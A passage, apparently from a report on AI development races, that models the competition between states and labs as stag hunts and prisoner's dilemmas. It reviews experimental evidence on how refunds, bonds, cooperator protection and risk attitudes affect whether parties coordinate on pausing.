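The model of Abraham and colleagues reduces the disagreement to a comparison of two quantities. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

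Let g = (½ − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains in expected prizes by accelerating alone. The payoffs then give

fear: P − S = g

temptation: T − R = g − c.

So the danger reduces the temptation but not the fear, since a country suffers c anyway once its rival accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c, and a stag hunt with a critical belief of g/c if c is larger.

For example, suppose that being first is worth 20 units more than being second, and that x is 20 per cent, so g is 6. If c is 4, both countries accelerate, and returning 3 of the 6 units that a lone cooperator loses doesn't change that. If c is 8, a country will cooperate only if it is at least 75 per cent confident that the other will too, and the same protection lowers that threshold to 60 per cent. Whether a fallback helps therefore depends on how much more countries believe first place is worth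 than second, how much they think carelessness improves the odds of getting it, and how much harm they think carelessness does to everyone. In the model, one reckless country causes all of that harm. If a second would add to it, P is lower, and a country has less to lose by cooperating alone.

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a state that races wins, based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper's formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing and a small advantage in capability counts for a lot. They imply that each state races whatever the other does if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and pauses whatever the other does if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, the states are in a stag hunt, where modest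 protection can matter. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of victory, the stag hunt range is about 0.8 to 5.9 times.

A lead can change the game even if everyone agrees about the danger. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, evenly matched states would be in a stag hunt. But if one state has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, whatever the other does. Protecting the leader would not change either state's choice.

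The laggard needs a reason to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This raises R for the laggard, which reduces its temptation to defect. However, the paper finds that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range.

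### What the race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But the model does not allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of victory, and the belief that it would does the most to turn a race into a stag hunt. Each team also chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to what it learns about the others.

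In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers can respond to each other's choices. They may always take precautions, never take them, or take them at first and then copy the other developer. Precautions require time and money, but a developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Strategies that do well become more common among developers.

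When the goal is close, the prize is large, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being careful if the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent. But careful strategies tend to win out only when the risk is above 78 per cent. At a risk of 75 per cent, careless developers made up 81 per cent of the population in the long run.

The payoffs behind these thresholds imply that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below about 67 per cent, and a stag hunt in which carelessness is risk dominant when the risk is between 67 and 78 per cent. Protection could therefore help in the upper range. At a risk of 75 per cent, protection worth only about an eighth of the payoff from joint safety would make caution risk dominant.

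Copying a rival's behavior, a strategy that resembles an escape clause, does not protect a careful developer when the goal is close, because by the time the developer reacts, the rival is already ahead and wins. When the goal is distant, losing one round matters little, so copying works well even if careless work is hard to detect. An escape clause is therefore least useful near the end of a race, unless the developer that invokes it can still catch up.

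In this model the disaster strikes the developer that took the risk. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) works the same way: the unsafe choice earns a company more in every round but may make it lose everything at the end. A private risk like this can make caution worthwhile without any agreement, while a shared risk gives each developer a reason to care about its rival's behaviour as well as its own.

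In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up with the leader. It waits less reliably when the rivals are more hostile.

The results of Fudenberg and Koh suggest that secrecy may matter more than the prize. In their model, two firms compete with no fixed end point and can change speed at any time. At low risk they race because each earns more when both race than when both slow down, so a fallback has no joint gain to protect. Once slowing down is better for both, it is also an equilibrium, because each firm can respond at once if the other speeds up. Firms that start level at the edge of safety and can see each other's progress therefore never face a prisoner's dilemma,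 but they can face one if new models stay hidden until release. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can survive only if the delay in seeing a rival's progress is short enough. With a longer delay, each firm gains by racing secretly, although both would prefer to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much stronger temptation. Three laboratories compete for a prize, and each commits a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. The contest for the prize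 accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, and the rest is because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The result therefore shows how strong the temptation to race would have to be to explain that speed, but not how strong it is. If it is that strong, compensating a laboratory that slows down alone would still leave its rivals a reason to speed up. In the model, publishing every advance immediately would remove that reason, because no laboratory could get ahead.

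### When the parties see different games

Developers who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which game they are in. Askell and colleagues point out that a less cautious company sees less harm in failing to reciprocate, which gives more cautious companies less reason to expect cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap", in which a party that thinks it is more likely than its rival to develop the technology safely has an extra reason to develop it first. Both parties may think this about themselves.

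Suppose each developer has a 60 per cent chance of having the payoffs of the original stag hunt and a 40 per cent chance of being tempted, with T = 10. Each knows only its own payoffs. A tempted developer never cooperates, so the chance of meeting a cooperator is at most 60 per cent. The others need 71 per cent, so nobody cooperates. If protection raises S to 4, the threshold falls to 33 per cent and every untempted developer can cooperate. If they do, both sides cooperate in 36 per cent of cases and only one does in 48 per cent. The lone cooperator needs the protection, so whoever provides it will often have to pay.

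A developer's willingness to buy protection is some evidence that it intends to cooperate, because an insurance policy that pays only cooperators is of no use to a developer that plans to hold back. But the evidence is weak if the premium is low. A tempted developer gains 5 units by persuading its rival to cooperate while it holds back, so it would spend 0.5 units on a policy that made it look trustworthy.

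A bond is harder to fake. Suppose each developer deposits 4 units, which go to its partner if it cheats while the partner cooperates. This raises S to 4 and lowers T for a tempted developer from 10 to 6. Even that developer is now in a stag hunt, with a critical belief of 1/4, because cheating a cooperative partner now earns it less than cooperating. Refusing to post the bond is a warning sign, but an honest developer might also refuse because it doesn't trust whoever would decide who had cheated.

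A request to keep spare chips ready is even more ambiguous. A frightened developer wants them in case its partner cheats, while a tempted one may want them to break away quickly. An inspector could control the chips and release them only if the other side broke the agreement. This would remove the head start a tempted developer was hoping for, with little loss to a frightened one.

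## What do experiments show about safe options and refunds?

Researchers can mostly only guess at the payoffs real AI developers face, but in a laboratory game the experimenter sets them. The experimenter can raise the payoff for a lone cooperator, keep the other payoffs fixed and count how many people cooperate. Economists have run stag hunt experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with students who play for small sums.

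### Protecting the lone cooperator

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports the most direct test of cooperator's protection. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new anonymous partner each round. They could not talk, and the instructions called the two actions "1" and "2". Joint cooperation always paid 90 points (R) and joint holding back always paid 60 (P), while S and T varied across games. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round at random and paid the students 35 cents for each point earned in that game.

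The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the last round, with the critical belief (also in per cent) in brackets.

| | S = 10 | S = 20 | S = 30 | S = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 25** | 57 (43) | 91 (38) | 96 (32) | 97 (24) |
| **T = 45** | 19 (53) | 40 (47) | 80 (40) | 96 (31) |
| **T = 65** | 10 (67) | 20 (62) | 36 (55) | 84 (44) |
| **T = 85** | 9 (91) | 11 (89) | 21 (86) | 50 (80) |

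Protection increased cooperation in every row. When T was 45, for example, cooperation rose from 19 per cent at the lowest S to 96 per cent at the highest. The bottom two rows are more like AI development, because T is above P. In those rows, most students held back only when S was 40, two-thirds of what they got when both held back. A small increase in protection had little effect. Raising S from 10 to 20 added 10 percentage points to cooperation when T was 65, and only about 3 when T was 85.

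The students also responded to protection more strongly than the critical belief implies. The critical belief is about 44 per cent when T is 65 and S is 40, and about 43 per cent when T is 25 and S is 10, but 84 per cent of students cooperated in the first game, which offers more protection, and 57 per cent in the second. The formula weights the regret of cooperating alone (P − S) and the regret of not cooperating when the other side did (R − T) equally, and the two were equal on average across the 16 games. By the last round, however, a change in P − S had nearly twice the estimated effect of an equal change in R − T. If this holds more widely, compensating lone cooperators is a better use of effort than penalising those who hold back alone, at least where the game is already a stag hunt.

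According to the theory of global games, people should cooperate when the critical belief is below 50 per cent and hold back when it is above. The students followed this pattern only partly, with cooperation ranging from 40 to 97 per cent in the eight games where it was risk dominant and from 9 to 50 per cent in the other eight. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the critical belief had a small effect on behaviour when it was above 50 per cent and a large effect when it was below. Protection may therefore have to be substantial before it raises cooperation much, but there is no single point at which it starts to work.

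Identical payoffs could also lead to opposite outcomes. When T was 25 and S was 10, one group of students ended up cooperating more than 90 per cent of the time and another less than 20 per cent. The two groups had different early experiences.

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 combinations of payoffs. Cooperation was again more common when the critical belief was lower, and the pattern became clearer as people gained experience. (Paying people in lottery tickets, meant to neutralise any dislike of risk, made no consistent difference.) But in games where the critical belief was between 50 and 90 per cent, average cooperation in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and some groups cooperated completely even though holding back was risk dominant.

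Some of this variation came from how the experimenters presented the games. When new groups of students played only one of the 16 games, they cooperated significantly more than students who had played it alongside the other 15. With T at 65 and S at 20, cooperation grew over time to a high level, whereas among students who played all 16 games it fell to 20 per cent. One reason may be that students carried expectations from one game to another. In the first round, they were more likely to cooperate in a game if the games next to it on the screen favoured cooperation.

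### When the safe option is too good

The critical belief also does not measure how attractive it is to hold back. In 2001 Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck published an experiment with three stag hunts that all had a critical belief of 80 per cent. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with partners drawn at random from their own group. The last two columns come from the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues.

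| R | T | P | S | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 75% | 71% |

(The percentages in the bottom row include 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.)

A player in the top row can get 35 or 40 for certain by holding back, and could gain at most 10 by cooperating. In the bottom row, holding back can yield anywhere from 12 to 42, so it is hardly a safe option. Players cooperated much more often in the bottom row, although they needed to be just as confident in the other side as players in the top row.

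The experimenters expected people to learn faster in the top row, where a wrong choice loses more than three times as much as in the bottom one. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), reports that behaviour did settle down sooner when more was at stake. A later experiment in the same pool varied the stakes and the relative riskiness of the two actions separately. Larger stakes made no difference to how often people cooperated if the relative riskiness stayed the same. Cooperation fell sharply when holding back was made safer compared with cooperating and the stakes were left alone.

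An AI company that can count on a comfortable income if an agreement fails, whether from an outside alternative or a generous floor, may therefore be less willing to join than its critical belief suggests. Not all the evidence supports this, however. Devetag and Ortmann also describe an experiment by Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom in which people responded to changes in risk dominance but not to changes in how much better it was for everyone to cooperate than for everyone to hold back.

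### Larger groups

A pause in AI development would need more than two parties, and groups find it much harder to cooperate than pairs do. The best-known evidence is a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Crawford (1997) analyses in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the *lowest* effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

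In the first round, 31 per cent of people chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1, but choices fell towards 1 within ten rounds. The payoffs explain why. If 1 and 7 were the only options, choosing 7 would be better only when the chance that all the others chose 7 was above 50 per cent. In a group of 16 people deciding independently, that requires each of the other 15 to be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

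In some sessions the experimenters then made effort free. Each person's earnings now depended only on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody lost anything by choosing 7 when others did not. This fully protected cooperators, and groups quickly reached the best outcome. When the experimenters brought the cost back, effort fell to the lowest level again. Protection worked while it lasted, but cooperating under it did not build enough trust for people to continue without it. A fund that protected members of an AI agreement for only the first year might likewise fail to build enough trust for them to keep cooperating in the second.

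Partial protection also seems to help, at least in small groups. Devetag and Ortmann report that Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort in groups of two and three, and found that people reached the best outcome significantly more often when the cost was low. A low cost gives partial protection because people have less to regret if they commit effort and others don't.

Pairs who stayed together in the 1990 experiment reached the best outcome, while people who changed partners every round moved little in either direction. In a later stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60 per cent of people cooperated in the first round if they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30 per cent if they would not. Someone with a lasting partner has reason to cooperate once as a signal, because there is time to benefit if the partner responds. The few developers at the frontier of AI deal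 with each other repeatedly, so they are more like the lasting pairs than like 16 strangers.

Groups can also start small and grow. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, noted that large groups had never coordinated efficiently in earlier experiments. He started with two people and gradually added others until there were 12. Some of these groups sustained higher effort than groups that started with 12 people, provided that newcomers knew what had happened before they joined. Weber paid 40 cents less for every outcome than the 1990 experiment had, so a lone cooperator lost 30 cents instead of gaining 10, but the contrast between small and large groups was similar with both sets of payoffs. For AI, this favours an agreement that begins with the two or three developers who trust each other most and admits others once it has a record they can examine.

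Another remedy is to make people pay to take part. In a 1993 experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned nine places in a similar game to 18 people in each round. Earnings depended on the middle effort in the group, which makes the game more forgiving. Without an auction, all six groups had settled on less than the best outcome. With it, Crawford reports, all eight groups bid the price so high that only the best outcome would cover it, and then reached that outcome within three to five rounds. Anyone who paid that price evidently expected the others to cooperate, and everyone could see this. Paying large bonds or insurance premiums could show the same expectation in an AI agreement, unless developers who were tempted to cheat paid them too.

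Communication also helps. In a stag hunt that paid 1,000 for joint cooperation, 800 for holding back and nothing for cooperating alone, Cooper and colleagues found that most people held back when they could not communicate. The problem disappeared when both players could announce their intentions. But Clark, Kay and Sefton found that announcements were less effective when holding back paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. This fits Morris and Shin's doubts about talk in games where holding back pays more when the other player cooperates, and AI developers should probably expect less from talk than the more favorable experiments suggest.

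Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In their view, the famous early failures came from unusually harsh conditions, and most of the changes that help people cooperate also make the experiments more realistic. They give particular weight to an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, in which people played 75 slightly different stag hunts within the same group of eight. In the games where holding back was risk dominant, 65 per cent cooperated over the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent over the last ten. AI development has some of the helpful conditions, such as small numbers and repeated contact, but lacks others. For example, players in these experiments learn the results of every round, whereas a developer may not know whether its rival has kept its word.

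### A money-back guarantee

The games discussed so far have all been stag hunts. Refund experiments usually use a different game, in which a group receives something valuable if enough members contribute, and even those who gave nothing benefit. Members are therefore tempted to let others contribute, as well as afraid that too few will.

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested two ways to get people to contribute to a group effort. A money-back guarantee returned contributions if the effort failed, which removed the fear of losing money on a failed effort. An enforced "fair share" rule made everyone contribute if the effort succeeded, which removed the chance to free ride. They repeated the experiment three times. The guarantee did no better than having no provision, while the fair-share rule increased contributions significantly.

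An invented example shows how this can happen. Five people each have 5 units and can contribute all or nothing. If at least three contribute, each of the five receives 10. The table shows how much a person gains or loses by contributing instead of keeping the money.

| How many of the other four contribute | No provision | Money-back guarantee | Enforced fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None or one** | −5 | 0 | −5 |
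| **Two** | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| **Three or four** | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The guarantee removes the loss in the top row, and the fair-share rule removes the loss in the bottom row. Which loss matters more depends on what people expect others to do. If each of the others is 30 per cent likely to contribute, the main risk is that the effort fails. Contributing then gains 0.9 units on average with the guarantee and loses 1.9 with the fair-share rule. If each is 70 per cent likely to contribute, the effort will probably succeed without one more contribution, so contributing loses 1.9 units on average with the guarantee and gains 0.9 with the fair-share rule.

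This is why Dawes and colleagues expected the guarantee to undermine itself. Someone who thinks it will persuade the others to contribute has less reason to do so. Under the fair-share rule, by contrast, confidence in the others makes contributing more attractive. The subjects' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues did not think it explained everything and thought people's motives mattered too.

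The result counts against refunds in any AI agreement that can succeed without all of its members. Suppose that a pause works if four of five developers keep it. A refund for those who join a failed pause does nothing to stop each developer from hoping to be the one that carries on. If every developer is essential, however, the bottom row of the table no longer applies, because nobody can free-ride on an agreement that would fail without them. A refund then deals with the only remaining problem, which is the risk of joining an agreement that fails.

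### Why do the refund results conflict?

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that other experiments, one by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker and one by Rapoport and Eshed-Levy, found that a promised refund increased contributions. It adds that contributions were also higher with a refund in the study by Dawes and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a refund has a modest effect or none.

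The height of the threshold probably explains some of it. List and Lucking-Reiley cite an experiment by Cadsby and Maynes in which refunds helped more when the threshold was relatively high. We would expect this from the table above, because a high threshold leaves less room for free-riding, which makes fear the larger part of the problem.

The choices people had may also matter. Dawes and colleagues let them give everything or nothing, while Isaac and colleagues let them decide how much to give. A refund might encourage people who would have given anyway to give more, which would not show up in an all-or-nothing experiment. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Rapoport and Eshed-Levy also used an all-or-nothing choice and still found an effect.

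In a field experiment, List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for computers at a new university research centre. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help fund a separate $3,000 computer. The letters varied in how much of the price the centre already had. They told three groups that the centre would return their donations if the group missed its target, and told the other three that it would spend the money on other expenses.

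| Already raised | Donors without refund | Donors with refund | Total without refund | Total with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 20 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | 33 | 31 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | 42 | 40 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The refund promise brought in 21 per cent more money but no more donors. Without it, 92 households gave an average of about $27, and with it, 91 gave about $33. If companies behaved like these donors, a refund would lead those already inclined to join an AI agreement to accept stricter terms, but it would not win over the reluctant ones. The comparison may understate what refunds can do. Donors who were not promised a refund had little to fear, because their money still went to the same centre if the appeal failed. A company that slowed down for an agreement that then collapsed would have no similar benefit to offset its loss.

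Money already raised made a much larger difference. When the centre had two-thirds of the price rather than a tenth, donations were more than five times as high, and more than twice as many households gave. A large early contribution makes success seem more likely and leaves less for others to do. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be for one or two leading developers to commit first and unconditionally, but the fear of cooperating alone discourages this. Protection might therefore achieve the most if it went to the developers who commit first.

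### Paying people when the agreement fails

An *assurance contract* is a commitment to contribute if enough others do. It has the same weakness as Avramopoulos's vote, since nobody gains by signing if the others refuse. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*, in which signers get a bonus if too few people sign.

Suppose three neighbours share a road that needs repairs. The work costs a contractor 90, and each neighbour values it at 50. The contractor asks each neighbour for 40 and will go ahead only if all three sign.

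| | Both others sign | At least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign an ordinary assurance contract** | 10 | 0 |
| **Sign a contract with a bonus of 5** | 10 | 5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary contract, all three neighbours may refuse, and the road stays as it is. The bonus makes signing the better choice for each neighbour, whatever the others do. If all three see this, they all sign, so the contractor pays no bonuses and makes a profit of 30. It can lose at most 10, if exactly one neighbour refuses.

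The bonus follows a similar logic to Avramopoulos's insurance, but the sums are much smaller. Nobody acts until everyone has signed, so there is no loss to cover, and the bonus only has to be large enough to make people prefer signing. If one of five developers refused, paying the other four a bonus of 0.5 units each would take 2 units, compared with the 24 the insurer might owe.

However, the scheme works only if every signature is required. If the contractor needed only two, a neighbour who expected the other two to sign would refuse and use the repaired road without paying. The bonus also can't be too large. At 20, two neighbours could sign, persuade the third to refuse and collect 40 between them. Split three ways, that is about 13 each, more than the 10 they would each get from a repaired road. Like the insurance, the scheme also fails if a developer can sign and then secretly carry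 on.

### "I will if you will"

People can also make their contributions depend on each other without refunds or bonuses. In an experiment reported in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983), members of small groups could each contribute a fixed sum, and the group received a benefit only if a certain number did so. When members could talk beforehand, they agreed on who would contribute, choosing exactly as many people as the threshold required.

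In the table of five people, this puts each chosen contributor in the middle row, where contributing leaves them better off under every rule. They have no reason to expect a free ride, because the benefit disappears if they drop out. They also have less reason to fear that their contribution will be wasted, because the others in the set are in the same position. AI developers could copy this with an agreement that names the essential companies and ends the pause if any of them leaves. Any one of those companies could then end the pause, just as one person can block a unanimous vote.

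Experimenters have also let groups form coalitions whose members promise to contribute to a shared benefit. In one experiment, groups provided significantly more of that benefit when a coalition needed everyone to join than when a smaller one was enough. Under the looser rule, each person can hope the coalition will form without them. Requiring everyone to join removes that hope but gives each person a veto. A veto does little damage in a small laboratory group where every member gains from the coalition, but it would do a lot of harm if one AI developer did not want the agreement at all.

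### From students to companies and states

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. People cooperated at different rates when they played 16 games instead of one, but either way they cooperated more when it was less risky. Nobody could use the percentages to predict how many AI developers would accept a pause, even if the developers' payoffs were known. Devetag and Ortmann point out that hardly any coordination experiments take their payoffs from real situations.

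The small sums are a weakness. Students in the main experiment of Dal Bó and colleagues earned between $17 and $41.50 for less than an hour's work, so even the lowest earner left with money. A state that fears for its independence may want far more confidence before it cooperates. It may also value protection against that loss much more, if such protection exists.

Laboratory fallbacks are also unusually reliable. The computer records who cooperated and the experimenter pays exactly what the instructions promise, so subjects can count on the refund. An AI developer could not be as sure that its insurer would pay, so the same protection would probably influence it less than it influences students.

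Another difference is that the students had 15 rounds to learn how others behaved, while an AI developer may face the decision to pause only once. When T was 65, raising S from 10 to 40 increased cooperation from 44 to 73 per cent in the first round and from 10 to 84 per cent in the last. Students new to the game were more willing to cooperate without protection, and protection changed their behaviour much less.

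## What changes when the parties differ in their attitude to risk?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the parties as *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about average payoffs. In practice, some parties will give up more expected gain than others to avoid uncertainty. A fallback removes some of that uncertainty, so we expect it to matter more to a cautious party than to a bold one.

### A cautious party and a risk-neutral one

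A common way to model caution is to value each payoff by its square root. A party that does this finds an even chance of 0 or 16 no better than 4 for certain, although the average is 8. In the original game it values R, T, P and S at 3, 2.65, 2.24 and 0. Its critical belief is therefore

2.24 / (0.35 + 2.24) = 0.86,

compared with 0.71 for a risk-neutral party.

Suppose one developer is risk-neutral, the other is cautious in this way, and each thinks the other is 75 per cent likely to cooperate. Only the risk-neutral developer is willing to cooperate. If it finds out how cautious its partner is, it will lower its 75 per cent estimate and decline to cooperate too.

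Protection that raises S to 4 lowers the critical belief to 0.40 for the cautious developer and 0.33 for the risk-neutral one. Both are now willing to cooperate, and the gap between their critical beliefs has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 7. The square root gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which is the one that protection improves. The risk-neutral developer was already willing to cooperate without protection, but it still benefits because its partner is now willing too.

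Designing a low-regret floor also matters more when a party is cautious. If a party can choose a floor that always pays 7, a risk-neutral party must be 78 per cent confident that the full agreement will succeed before trying it instead, and the cautious party 88 per cent. If a failed agreement reverts to the floor after a loss of 3 units, these thresholds fall to 60 and 65 per cent.

### Which outcome survives mistakes?

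Game theorists also study where a large group ends up if its members play the same game repeatedly. For example, 100 people might play with random partners. From time to time, one of them checks how many people are cooperating and chooses whichever action is better, but occasionally picks the worse one by mistake. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare.

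In the original game, 72 people have to cooperate by mistake before cooperating becomes the better choice in a group where everyone is holding back, while only 29 have to hold back by mistake before holding back becomes the better choice in a group where everyone is cooperating. When mistakes are rare, 29 of them are far more likely than 72, so the group spends nearly all its time holding back. Raising S to 4 means that 34 mistakes are enough to move the group to cooperation and 67 are needed to move it back, so cooperation becomes the stable outcome.

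The effect of caution on this process is the subject of a paper by Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. In their model, a person values an uncertain payoff X at

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)],

where E stands for the average. A negative β means caution, a positive β means boldness, and at zero the formula gives the ordinary average. For small β, the value is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. They prove that when one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, bolder groups tend towards the first and more cautious groups towards the second. This is true whether all mistakes are equally likely or costly mistakes are rarer.

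In the original game, a party that holds back gets at least 5, while one that cooperates could get as little as 0. Without protection, cooperation is stable only if β, which measures boldness, is above about 0.17. People that bold would value an even chance of 9 or 0 at about 6.1, above its average of 4.5, so it would be unwise to rely on boldness alone.

The same formula shows that protection can widen the gap between cautious and risk-neutral parties. A party with β = −0.5 values an even chance of 9 or 0 at only 1.4. Setting S at 4 lowers its critical belief from 98 per cent to 74 per cent, but the gap between it and a risk-neutral party grows from about 27 percentage points to about 40. The cautious party benefits from the protection but will still refuse many agreements that others would accept.

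Mohammadi and colleagues also show that an equilibrium with both the higher payoff and the better worst case is stable whatever people's risk attitudes. Cooperation had both advantages in some of the games that Dal Bó and colleagues used. When T was 25 and S was 40, for example, a student who held back could get as little as 25, while one who cooperated got at least 40. But for AI developers, T is probably above P. The worst case for a party that holds back is then P, so protection would have to cover the whole loss before cooperation had the better worst case.

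### When cautious and bold parties mix

In that model, everyone in a group has the same attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, consider a group of bold and cautious members and find that it can split permanently, with only the bold members cooperating.

In one example, the payoffs are R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Thirty per cent of the people are very bold (β = 2) and cooperate if they expect more than 2 per cent of the others to do so. The rest are cautious (β = −0.5) and cooperate only if they expect more than 88 per cent to do so. If only the bold people cooperate, the share of cooperators is 30 per cent. That is above the threshold for the bold and far below the threshold for the cautious, so nobody wants to switch.

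In this situation, bold parties get 1.2 on average and cautious parties get 2.3. The overall average is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 each would get if all held back and less than half of the 4 each would get if all cooperated. Every party would prefer full cooperation, even after accounting for its own attitude to risk.

Such a split is an equilibrium whenever the bold group's share of the population, p, lies between the two groups' critical beliefs. Call these τ₁ for the bold and τ₂ for the cautious. For the split to be stochastically stable in a large population, p must satisfy the stronger condition

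2τ₁ ≤ p ≤ 2τ₂ − 1.

The left side ensures that moving from universal holding back to the split takes no more mistakes than moving back, and the right side ensures the same for moving from universal cooperation to the split. In the example, p is 0.30, which lies between the limits of 0.04 and 0.76. With 100 people, it takes 3 mistakes to move from universal holding back to the split and 28 to move back. It takes 13 mistakes to move from universal cooperation to the split and 58 to move back.

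The condition can hold only if the critical beliefs are more than 50 percentage points apart. In the original game, those of the risk-neutral and square-root parties are only 15 points apart, so a mixture of the two would not split permanently. Without protection they would all end up holding back, and with S at 4 they would all end up cooperating.

Mohammadi and colleagues propose making some members bolder. In a group of 100 risk-neutral people with the same payoffs, setting β to 2 for at least 34 of them makes universal cooperation stable. Adding bold newcomers instead would require 51. Changing too few people can do harm, because any share between about 4 per cent and a third produces the split and lowers the average payoff. Making those few even bolder does not solve the problem.

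The proposal is meant mainly for autonomous agents, because designers can choose how their agents respond to risk. Nobody can set a government's attitude to risk this way, but cooperator's protection can lower the cautious group's critical belief without making anyone bolder. In the example with a 30 per cent bold minority, raising S from 0 to 1.5 lowers that belief from 88 to 54 per cent. According to the paper's formulas, this is enough to make universal cooperation stable.

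These results describe the very long run, and the paper does not estimate how long a group would take to reach it. The model also assumes many people who meet in pairs, whereas a pause in AI development would involve a handful of companies that may decide only once. The more useful lesson is probably that a few bold volunteers can remain a minority if the others gain from their restraint and are too cautious to join.

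### Does measured risk aversion predict who cooperates?

If risk attitudes matter this much, people who avoid gambles should also avoid cooperating in stag hunts. The evidence for this is surprisingly mixed.

*Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2011) compared the choices of 167 George Mason University students in a ten-round stag hunt with their choices between 20 pairs of lotteries. The lottery choices implied that the average student valued money at roughly its square root, as in the worked example. But the more cautious students were not significantly less likely to cooperate, and the pairs they played in were not significantly less successful.

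Patience made more difference. The experimenters measured it by asking students to choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. If both members of a pair were one standard deviation more patient, they were 15 percentage points more likely to cooperate with each other in a given round. Individually, patient students were only slightly more likely to cooperate, but they changed their minds less often, which made it easier for a partner to match them.

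The design may have hidden some of the effect of caution. Players kept the same partner for all ten rounds and learned only their own earnings. Because holding back always paid the same, players could tell what their partner had done only by cooperating. A cautious student might therefore have cooperated early to find out whether cooperating was safe. In an earlier three-round experiment, Al-Ubaydli found that risk-averse people cooperated less, though he did not control for other traits.

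Players cannot learn this way in a single game, but Neumann and Vogt (2009), in *Do Players' Beliefs or Risk Attitudes Determine The Equilibrium Selections*, found no effect of risk attitude there either. Thirty-six people in Magdeburg played one stag hunt with a critical belief of 65 per cent, then chose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the game. The 21 who cooperated and the 15 who held back did not differ significantly in how much risk they accepted in the lotteries. However, the median cooperator gave an 80 per cent chance that the partner would cooperate, while the median person who held back gave 30 per cent.

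This is weaker evidence against an effect of risk attitude than it may seem. Most of the 36 participants switched from the risky lottery to the safer one at nearly the same point, so their caution varied little. The experimenters also asked people to predict their partner's action after they had chosen their own, and 86 per cent predicted the same action. Some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

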